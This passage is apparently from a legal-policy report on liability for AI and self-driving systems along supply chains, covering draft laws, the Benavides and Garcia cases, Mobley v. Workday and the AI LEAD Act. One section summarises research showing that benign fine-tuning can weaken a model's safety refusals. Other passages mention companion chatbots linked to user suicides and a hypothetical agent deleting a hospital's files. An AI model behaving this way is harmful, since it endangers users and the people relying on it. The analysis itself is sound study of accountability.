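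### China: the manufacturer handles the violation

On 25 August 2026, China's legislature gave a first reading to a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Under the draft, if a car breaks a traffic rule while its self-driving function is active, its manufacturer or importer "shall be responsible for handling the violation", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer that blames something other than the self-driving function must provide evidence, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026).

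The draft treats a car with driver assistance as an ordinary car. For now, this affects far more people than its treatment of self-driving cars. By the industry ministry's measure, 70.5% of passenger cars in China had driver assistance in 2026, while the first cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions had only begun to operate in designated areas.

Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the manufacturer will be responsible if an accident occurs while the self-driving function is active, but Xinhua refers to a violation. A company that must deal with a fine for running a red light does not necessarily owe damages to a pedestrian the car hit. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation or product liability.

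The draft brings self-driving cars into China's compulsory motor insurance scheme, so an injured pedestrian could claim from an insurer. It also encourages manufacturers, importers and owners to buy commercial cover, but it does not settle who bears losses above the compulsory cover.

The draft also leaves a gap when the system switches itself off a second before a crash, because self-driving was technically not active at the moment of impact. An expert told Yicai that the draft leaves such cases to later regulations and the courts. Zheng also warned that a carmaker could deactivate or tamper with the system to avoid liability, and wants clearer rules on storing and protecting the data. The British Act deals with part of this problem. A user who takes over cannot be prosecuted for an offence that results from something the car did beforehand, provided they then drive as well as a careful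 and competent driver would.

The draft was not yet law in September 2026. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so its wording may still change.

### The United States: state law and a Florida jury

The United States has no national liability law for self-driving cars. An injured person relies on the ordinary state law of negligence and defective products, and some states have added statutes of their own. Jones Day describes three approaches:

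- Tennessee treats the automated driving system as the driver when deciding whether the vehicle's owner is liable. A computer system has no money, so an injured person who cannot hold the owner liable must find a company to sue.
- California lets the police cite self-driving vehicles for traffic violations, which does not decide who compensates an injured person.
- Michigan, Florida and Nevada limit a carmaker's liability when another company modifies its vehicle after sale.

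*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows what ordinary law can do when a driver and a carmaker both contribute to a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

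In August 2025 a jury found Autopilot defective and Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss, made up more than four-fifths of the total.

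The two smaller sums are Tesla's share of the victims' losses, which the jury put at $129 million. Florida uses proportionate liability in such cases, so Tesla owed a third of the losses and McGee was responsible for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla. Tesla would then have had to seek about $86 million from McGee, and few drivers have that much money or insurance.

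Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

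The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw the verdict out or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the losses, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

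*Benavides* is only indirect evidence about self-driving cars because McGee was legally the driver and was supposed to be watching the road. Jones Day notes that juries in other cases have sided with Tesla and found that driver error was the main cause, even with Autopilot engaged. If nobody has a duty to watch the road, a carmaker loses driver error as its most effective argument, but the injured person must still prove a defect or negligence.

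Congress has not filled the gap. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for H.R. 8870, a transport funding bill that includes provisions from the AMERICA DRIVES Act, a separate proposal on automated vehicles. An amendment by Representative Vince Fong would, in certain circumstances, shield ride-hailing companies such as Uber from liability for owning or maintaining the network their drivers use. *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) reports that the amendment would override state laws that hold these companies responsible for their drivers. Fong says it would curb frivolous lawsuits and lower fares, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader calls it an escape from accountability. In June the bill was on its way to the full House.

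Federal regulators are working on safety tests for how self-driving cars behave (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). The tests will set standards for vehicles but won't determine who compensates an injured person.

### One company's driving system in another company's car

The closest parallel to a general AI model is a driving system that one company develops and another company puts in its cars. Suppose a software developer supplies a driving system to a carmaker, which installs it at the factory and sells the cars to a taxi company. The system mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, and the cyclist suffers losses of £1 million. Each law gives a different answer:

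| | Who pays the cyclist first | Who is responsible for the driving | Does the law name the software developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi company's insurer | The self-driving entity, once the 2024 Act is in operation | Only if it puts the car forward for authorisation |
| Germany | The taxi company as keeper, through its insurer | Keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer each have duties | No |
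| China (draft) | The compulsory insurer, up to its limit | The car's manufacturer or importer | No |
| United States | Whichever company the cyclist sues successfully, or its insurer | Depends on the state | Generally no |

Only the British scheme lets the software developer be the named company, in which case the regulator deals directly with the company that can correct the software. If the carmaker is named instead, it must keep the car safe for its whole life, even though it may not be able to change the software. It would need a contract guaranteeing updates for perhaps fifteen years, and would still have a problem if the developer went out of business after five. The pharmacy with the medicine assistant depends on its model's developer in much the same way.

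Under the German and Chinese rules, the public and the regulator can easily tell which company to approach, because the carmaker's badge is on the car. The rules leave the carmaker to control its supplier through the supply contract, much as the ordinary law on car parts does.

None of these laws determines how the developer and the carmaker ultimately split the £1 million. In Britain, the taxi company's insurer pays the cyclist, then seeks reimbursement. If the misreading makes the car defective, the insurer can recover the full sum from the carmaker as the car's producer. The carmaker then seeks reimbursement from the developer, but if their contract caps the developer's liability at £100,000, the carmaker bears the other £900,000.

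The insurer might also have a claim against the developer. If the developer was negligent towards the cyclist, the wording of the 2018 Act makes it liable to the insurer for the same amount. The cyclist never agreed to the £100,000 cap, so the cap should not limit the insurer's claim either. The developer could then owe the insurer the full £1 million, unless the carmaker had promised to indemnify the developer. Suing the carmaker will often be easier, because the insurer has to prove only that the car was defective. The insurer may have to prove negligence against a company that supplied only software, since software alone probably does not count as a product under the English strict liability statute.

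The insurer needs evidence for either claim. A crash like this could come from the driving system, a dirty camera, a missed update or a person who took over too late. The Department for Transport expects cars to record when self-driving starts and stops and when a person brakes or steers, and to record more detailed sensor data if there is a collision. The companies that built the car and its software will hold much of this data. The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data they need for claims. The department is considering how to do that while protecting privacy and trade secrets, but had not published its decision by late July 2026.

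Under the American statutes on modified vehicles, the carmaker's liability depends on who installs the driving system. Suppose the carmaker sells an ordinary van, and the developer later adds sensors and a computer that drives it. In Florida, the carmaker is then liable only for defects that were in the van when it left the factory, so a cyclist hit because of the driving system has to seek compensation from the developer. If the carmaker installs the same system on its own production line, that protection does not apply, and the cyclist can sue the carmaker for the defective car.

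## How far is a general AI model like a car part?

A brake does one job, and its maker can specify how it should perform, test it against that specification, and expect faulty brakes to fail in similar ways. A general AI model has thousands of uses, nobody can fully describe what it will do, and its developer may keep running and changing it after a customer has built a product around it. Some questions from the law on car parts are still useful for models, such as who chose the use and who could most easily have prevented the harm. That law is less useful where it is based on the assumption that a part stops changing once it leaves the factory.

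### Five factors from the law on components

Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, draws principles for AI from the law on suppliers of components and raw materials. An AI system goes through at least three stages (programming, fine-tuning and implementation), and different companies may carry out each stage or sell something that goes into it, such as labelled data. When the system harms someone, Botero Arcila argues, courts should consider several factors:

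- The companies' relative expertise. The developer knows the model, and the pharmacy knows medicines.
- The stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. The court in *Verge* asked something similar about the garbage truck's reversing alarm.
- The context in which the system operates. The same model may write birthday poems in one product and give doses in another.
- Whether the supplier of a component should foresee the particular use and its risks.
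- How far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm. This is broader than section 5 of the Restatement, which asks whether the supplier of a sound part helped to integrate it into the finished design.

In version B of the pharmacy accident, where the pharmacy entered the wrong dose and switched off its check, all five factors favor holding the pharmacy liable. Version A is harder because the developer had the expertise to correct the unit conversion and could have done it once for everyone, but the pharmacy chose to let patients rely on the answers. A list of factors does not settle such conflicts, so two judges could reach different results on the same facts. In a report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposes that companies share responsibility where someone can show fault, with easier proof for injured people and stricter liability in some cases.

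### Many uses and no full specification

Courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a bolt, or of Teflon, liable for what a buyer builds with it. A general model has far more uses than either, so the same reasoning favours holding the deployer liable, because it chose the use. In Stanford Law School's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, the law professor Mark Lemley also starts from the view that liability generally falls on the company that deploys the technology, though that company may then have a claim against the developer.

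But courts protected those suppliers because of the cost of studying every buyer's product. A developer can know without visiting the pharmacy that people will ask a chatbot about medicines, and that a model which confuses units is dangerous wherever it calculates quantities. That danger resembles the pressure left in the air valve, where one set of warnings could have suited every buyer. Generality is therefore a good defence only against dangers peculiar to one product.

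How much a developer can foresee also depends on how one describes the risk. Abungu (2026) expects injured people to describe it in general terms and defendants to describe the particular error. The pharmacy's customer would say that models sometimes get doses wrong. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted a fivefold error from one way of phrasing one question. Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that excusing the developer because the path to the harm was novel or obscure misplaces responsibility. But a description as broad as "models make mistakes" would make every harm foreseeable and leave the developer answerable for every product, which the component rule is meant to prevent. A court would need something in between, such as "errors of calculation in answers about medicines".

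The lack of a specification causes a different problem. An engineer can measure a brake against its drawings, but the Ada Lovelace Institute finds that the novelty, complexity and rapid change of AI models make it difficult to standardise or even precisely specify their features. Ramakrishnan traces part of this difficulty to the central stage of training, an automated search that finds the model's weights by trial and error, so nobody designs them. A jury can sensibly ask whether the developer should have given the model different standing instructions, but it makes less sense to ask for an "alternative design" of a tendency that nobody designed. The better question is whether more testing would have revealed the tendency. The lack of a specification doesn't favour either company, and it mainly hurts the injured person, who has nothing to compare the model with.

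### Errors that are hard to trace

A fault can be harder to trace in a model than in a broken brake, which a laboratory can examine. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions because its settings allow some randomness. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg also cite research in which redundant words alone significantly degraded the output. Several mistakes may contribute to one accident, and Botero Arcila, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, says they are hard to identify because many companies are involved and AI systems are opaque.

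Hacker and Holweg treat every answer as the joint product of the developer and the company that customised the model. To separate their contributions, they suggest keeping the original model and giving it the question that led to the harm. If it behaves properly under standard conditions, the fault probably lies in the customisation or the setting. Because answers vary, one replay would not be enough. Suppose testers ask each version 1,000 times how much painkiller to pour. If the original gives the fivefold dose 40 times and the pharmacy's customised version gives it 42 times, the customisation did not cause the error. If the original never gives it, the customisation probably did.

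This would not resolve version C, in which the model and the pharmacy's data each work as documented but fail together. It also requires a copy of the original model, and if the developer runs the model on its own computers, only the developer can keep one. The difficulty of tracing errors is therefore a reason to make whoever holds the records produce them, not a reason to hold either company liable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise.

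### A part that its maker can still change

A brake company loses control of a brake on delivery. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* says that product law's "time of sale" framework assumes the defect exists when the product leaves the manufacturer. But a model that customers use through an interface stays with its developer. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, a law firm's summary of research, explains that programs used to pass from company to company, whereas now the data does, and each company keeps control of the system it provides.

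This control is a reason to hold the developer liable for as long as it lasts. If an update changes how the model reads units, the pharmacy's earlier tests no longer protect its customers. Between updates, the developer also has the job of watching for misuse, which a brake maker doesn't have. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer's employees might fail to notice someone misusing the model or fine-tuning it maliciously, which would be a failure by staff rather than a flaw in the model.

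*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) generalises the point by dividing an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and allocating liability for a failed layer to the company that controls it. The pharmacy would not be responsible for a model it cannot change, even if it were recorded as the assistant's owner. It could take on some of that responsibility, for instance by choosing automatic updates when the developer also offers a fixed version.

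### When the buyer changes the part

When a car maker files down a brake pad to make it fit, anyone can see the change. The effects of fine-tuning are less visible, and a company that trains a model on medical records may also change how the model responds to requests unrelated to medicine. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model will do and how risky it is, and wants liability to be assigned according to control.

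Experiments show that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on harmless medical, legal or programming data can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. It also reports that earlier researchers found the same effect after training a leading model on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples. A company that tested only its model's medical answers could miss the change. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites similar findings across several families of models and in biomedicine, finance and law. According to research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training may be easy to disturb because it mainly shapes the first few words of an answer, or because it depends on a small part of the model's weights.

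Refusals are only part of safety, though. As Seth and colleagues acknowledge, a model that refuses everything would score well on refusals. These experiments also provide little evidence of how often a fine-tuned model gets a dose wrong, and there is even less evidence of actual injuries. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes verifiable examples of harm from modified models as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

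Seth and colleagues argue that the company that did the fine-tuning is typically best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage exists only in its version. That is a reason to hold the deployer liable. But a small deployer may weaken the safeguards without knowing it, and Williams and colleagues add that a deployer working through an interface may lack the access to correct the problem. The developer also can't easily call the problem unforeseeable, now that so much research describes it. Hacker and Holweg write that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations or to warn about them. A developer that sells fine-tuning and never tells customers to repeat their safety tests should share the fault.

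How much a customer changes a model is only a rough guide to the customer's responsibility. Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model, from writing prompts to connecting documents, fine-tuning and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The customer's influence over the answers generally grows along that scale. But a prompt that tells a chatbot to pose as a doctor, without safeguards, may add more danger than extensive fine-tuning on data about machinery. This problem arises in EU law when deciding which modifications are substantial enough to make the customer a manufacturer.

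If the developer has released the weights, it cannot see most of these changes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small released models. The developer's loss of control is a reason to place liability on whoever altered or deployed the copy. Williams and colleagues think a company holding the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an interface.

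However, the developer controlled the decision to release the model, and a court can judge how much care it took beforehand. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that injured people should have a claim against a developer that published a model without training it to avoid harmful answers. The case is much less clear if the developer installed safeguards and someone else removed them, because such claims might make open release too expensive. Claims over released models are also harder to prove because the developer can't log who uses a downloaded copy and how, as it can when people use the model through an interface.

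### Who knows what, and who sees the same error twice

Courts already compare what a supplier and a buyer knew, as they did with the diesel engine in the gasoline tanker. The same comparison is easy to apply to a general model, but it often counts against both parties. The developer may know how often its model confuses units, and the pharmacy knows that many of its labels have only the instruction "take as directed". Hacker and Holweg would therefore have each party test what it understands. The developer tests the original model on standard measures and publishes the known risks, and the customer tests the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. A developer that hides a known fault has not done its share, even if the pharmacy chose the use. The pharmacy, in turn, cannot rely entirely on the developer's tests if it skips its own.

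Some errors are too rare for any one customer to find. Suppose a flaw produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions about doses, and 5,000 businesses each handle 20,000 such questions a year. A single business would see the error about once in five years, but together they would see it 1,000 times a year. If their complaints reach the developer, it has far better evidence of the flaw than any one customer does, and it can protect all of them with one repair.

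A general model can carry the same fault into a hospital, a bank and a school, which is a strong reason to hold the developer liable. Car parts repeat their faults too, as Takata's airbags did, but usually within one industry. A general model's customer base can also grow very quickly. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

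### Looking at the whole arrangement

In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) argue that looking for a faulty output with one technical cause makes AI accidents seem more mysterious than they are. They treat the hazard as a combination of what the system lets people do, where people use it, and how the organisations around it work. This idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with accidents in partly automated systems for decades. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the field's core assumption is that technical choices about a model cannot make an AI system safe on their own.

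Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, illustrates this with companion chatbots, some of whose users killed themselves. Nobody controls a chatbot's output as a car maker controls an airbag. But in more than one case, companies marketed companion chatbots to people with mental ill-health and made them available to children, and users could choose abusive personas. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple chatbots, so companies could have foreseen the danger of this arrangement even if they could not have predicted exactly what a chatbot would say.

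In version C of the pharmacy accident, a court using this approach would examine the vague label, the strength recorded without units, and the check that looked only at milligrams. The pharmacy could foresee that customers would ask for volumes, and it could have checked volumes. The developer could foresee that businesses would supply numbers without units, and it could have made the model ask for them. Both may have been careless even though every part met its specification. Under the component rule, a court first decides whether the part was sound, so it might release the developer before considering whether the developer was careless.

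According to Reed and colleagues, Fraser and Suzor also hold that accountability is coherent only if the same party has both knowledge and control. The pharmacy looks more at fault in version C by that test, because it could read both manuals and controlled the connection between the database and the model. The approach handles failures of interaction better than the one in section 5, but it is less predictable because almost any arrangement looks dangerous after an accident, and a finding that two companies contributed does not determine each company's share of the liability.

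### A raw material, a service or a hired professional?

Some critics would drop the comparison with parts. Developers would gain most from a comparison with raw materials, since a steel mill is not normally liable for a badly designed bridge. That comparison fits a released model that has had little safety training and that the buyer must adapt. It fits most commercial models poorly, because their developers train them to refuse some requests, set limits on their use and advertise what they can do. Unlike the maker of Teflon, a developer that promotes its model's medical skill invites medical use.

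A model behind an interface also looks like a service, since the customer pays for access and receives nothing to keep. *Product Liability Law and AI* (2024) observes that product law assumes physical objects moving along a linear chain. Ramakrishnan adds that product law directs jurors to the finished product and away from how the developer tested, released and monitored it. If a developer uses a separate model to monitor its public ones for misuse, and that model misses a cyberattack, a product claim might depend on whether the monitoring model counts as a component of something the developer sold, which has little to do with whether the developer was careful. An article in Lawfare likewise objects that the product framework plays down the conduct of decision-makers.

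These objections are stronger against strict liability than against the questions in the parts cases. *MacPherson* was itself a negligence case. Whatever a court calls the model, it can ask who chose the use, who knew of the danger and who could most easily have prevented it. The label mostly affects what the injured person has to prove.

An assistant that gives medical advice also resembles a hired professional, and employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison fits AI agents, which are less predictable than employees, may tolerate different risks from the company using them, and cannot reliably explain their decisions. Ramakrishnan considers a model that wrongly tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent, like a professional who makes things up.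 If it took the answer from a faulty database, the model may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape this form of liability despite having connected the model to that database. Comparing the model's error rate with that of human professionals also stops being useful once nearly all doctors use the same model, because its errors become the professional standard.

The comparison also leaves open whose employee the model would be. The pharmacy gives the model its daily instructions, but the developer trained it and can withdraw it. To choose between them, a court would have to ask which company controlled the behaviour that caused the harm and which knew of the danger, and it would ask the same questions about a car part.

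## Whom can an injured person sue in the United States?

Congress has not passed an AI liability law, so an injured person relies mainly on state law, especially negligence and product liability. The company whose name is on the product is usually the easiest to sue. The law is much less clear on whether the injured person can also sue a company further up the supply chain. The best-known ruling on that point came from a Florida chatbot case, which the companies settled before a jury heard the evidence.

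### The claim against Google

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

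The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took its account of Google's role in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) from Garcia's complaint. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two founders left that November and launched their app almost a year later. From May 2023, Google supplied their company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

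Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims against it go ahead. She applied the component rule from section 5 of the Restatement, and found that Garcia had alleged enough at each step:

- Google supplied a component. The complaint said that the model underlying the app was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
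- Google substantially participated in building that component into the app. The complaint said the app would not have existed as a product without Google's computers and chips.
- The combination was defective and caused the death, because a model that imitated human mannerisms led Sewell to treat its words as a real person's.

On the first step, Conway set a limit that protects many developers. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. She compared this to a case in which a generic drug's maker had copied the brand-name label, and the brand-name companies had not supplied a part just because someone imitated them. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a research paper should not be liable for every model that draws on it.

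The second step looks weaker because Conway's reasoning about participation relies on computing power, which many unrelated businesses also rent, and not on any work by Google's engineers on the app. She distinguished an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with Saturn but still had not participated substantially in the design of the car. Renting out chips does not seem like more substantial participation than designing the seats.

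Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It said the two companies were "entirely separate" and it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, as The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) reports. Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

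Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia would have to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. A company is not liable for aiding and abetting if it should have known but did not, or if it only provided routine services. Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers supported the allegation that it knew. Conway also found that Google had fitted its services to Character Technologies' particular needs, unlike Twitter, which the Supreme Court had declined to hold liable for giving terrorists the same service as everyone else. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers is more like Twitter.

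### How much the ruling decided

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the case to continue. If company records had later shown that the founders wrote their model from scratch after leaving Google, the component claim could have failed at summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence. Even lawyers blur the distinction between alleged and proven facts. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, write that Google "thus" substantially participated in integrating its models, but Conway found only that the allegations supported that theory.

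In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that Google may have fixed the problems its employees raised in 2021, or believed that Character Technologies had fixed them. In either case, Google would not have knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. Goldman adds that the judge could not consider such evidence yet.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement in principle covered several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reports that its terms are secret and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Other judges may find Judge Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a ruling by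 one federal trial judge does not bind them.

Google's alleged involvement was also unusually close. It had employed the founders, studied the risks of their earlier model, powered the new one, and later licensed it and hired the founders back. The developer that sells the pharmacy access to a model has no such ties to the pharmacy. Character Technologies also trained the model used in its own app, so the case did not test liability under the usual arrangement, in which one company trains a model and another builds a product on it.

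In a component claim under that usual arrangement, nobody would dispute that the developer supplied the model, which Google contested. But it would be much harder than in Google's case to show that the developer helped design the pharmacy's assistant. The injured customer would have a better chance under the other half of section 5, which covers parts that are defective in themselves.

Goldman worries that under Conway's reasoning, any company that supplies a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for the harm the product does. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models and sell only their own products. The ruling does not go that far, because it depended on Google's participation. The worry is more serious where the alleged defect is in the model itself. If a court decided that sounding human is a defect, every company that supplies a human-sounding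 model could face liability, even without a deal like Google's.

### Product, service or speech

Two disputes in the case could decide whether a developer faces strict liability, or any liability at all. One is whether a chatbot counts as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes Character Technologies' argument that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. If a court accepts this argument for a model, the component claim also fails because it is part of product law, but the injured person can still sue for negligence.

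Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than ideas or expressions. She followed a Florida court that had let a person struck by a Lyft driver sue over the design of Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Only the mannerisms could plausibly come from a general model. The rest are choices a deployer makes, so the distinction between design and expression makes strict liability claims easier to bring against the deployer than against the developer. In Goldman's view, the distinction cannot be maintained because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

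The companies' argument about speech is a greater threat to injured people's claims. They said that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, including negligence, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the companies could rely on their users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The companies had compared the output to video games without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. Goldman calls this clearly wrong because speech consists of words strung together. If a higher court agrees with him, a developer could have a defence whenever its model's words caused the harm, though courts would still have to decide how far that defence covers a false statement about a drug dose. The defence would be less useful when the harm came from an action, such as an AI agent deleting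 a hospital's files.

On the ordinary negligence claim, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Both conditions matter under Florida law. A developer that runs its model on its own computers would have difficulty denying control, while one that published the weights could more plausibly deny it.

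### Suing a vendor as the employer's agent

An injured person can also sue a software company under laws other than product law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

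The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could count as an agent, because employers had allegedly given its software their traditional task of rejecting applicants. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent of the employers who sort applicants with it, because the spreadsheet only carries out their instructions. In May 2025 Lin let the plaintiff's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and no court has found that it does.

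Mobley did not need to show that the software was a product or that it was defective under product liability law. His argument depends on what the employers delegated, so it suits a system that makes decisions in the deployer's place better than one that drafts letters. It also depends on statutes that cover agents. The pharmacy's customer could not use those statutes and would need to show that the developer itself was negligent or had supplied a defective product.

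The theory applies to the company that sold the screening tool, which may not have trained the model inside it. If Workday had built its tool on another company's general model, the employers would still have delegated the decision to Workday, and Mobley would need a further argument to hold the developer liable. *Mobley* and *Garcia* therefore do not resolve the central case, in which a developer sells standard access to a model and an independent company builds a harmful product with it.

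### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal proposal would start with the developer. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the US Senate in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. They could hold a developer liable on any of four grounds:

- It did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
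- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it, in a foreseeable way. This is strict liability.

The bill addresses some difficulties in applying product law to models. Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the behaviour. A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. However, design claims depend on the state of the system at the time of "sale or distribution", which is hard to apply to a model that its developer updates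 every month.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the system, contrary to its intended use, and caused the harm by doing so. It would also be liable as a developer if it made a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own fine-tuning service has the developer's permission, so it probably would not have made a substantial modification, even if the training weakened the model's safeguards.

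Under the bill, a use the developer intends is never misuse. If the developer does not specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the developer's target market and how the developer distributes the system. If a model is sold to everyone, almost any use could count as intended, so developers have a strong reason to publish narrow lists of permitted uses.

The bill barely addresses careless deployers. A pharmacy that ignored months of complaints about wrong doses would have neither modified the model nor intentionally misused it. Its customer could presumably still sue for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

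Suppose the customer sues both companies under the bill. The court must release the pharmacy if the developer is a party to the case, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay, unless the pharmacy is liable for modification or misuse. If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the pharmacy owes whatever the developer would have owed. It may then seek that money from the developer, though this right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. A deployer would therefore take on more risk by building on a model from a small or foreign developer. To limit that risk, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

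The bill's rule for shared fault is badly drafted. It makes each company jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If the developer caused 60% of a $1 million loss, joint and several liability would normally let the customer collect the full $1 million from it, but liability for its portion would limit that to $600,000. A court would have to choose between the two.

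It is also unclear which companies are deployers. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The pharmacy wrote the assistant's instructions, connected the database and put its name on the assistant. A court could call it a deployer of the model but a developer of the assistant, and it would then lose the protection the bill gives to deployers. The bill works best when one company sells a finished AI system and another uses it unchanged.

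The bill would also forbid a developer to use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, such terms would be unenforceable, including in consumer terms of use. The $50,000 cap in the pharmacy's contract would be open to challenge, but the word "unreasonably" suggests that some caps would be allowed.

The bill went to committee on the day the senators introduced it, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists no later progress.

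### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed protecting developers instead. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act covers AI that a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses while serving a client. If an error by the AI caused the client a loss, the client could not sue the developer. The professional would still owe the client the usual standard of care.

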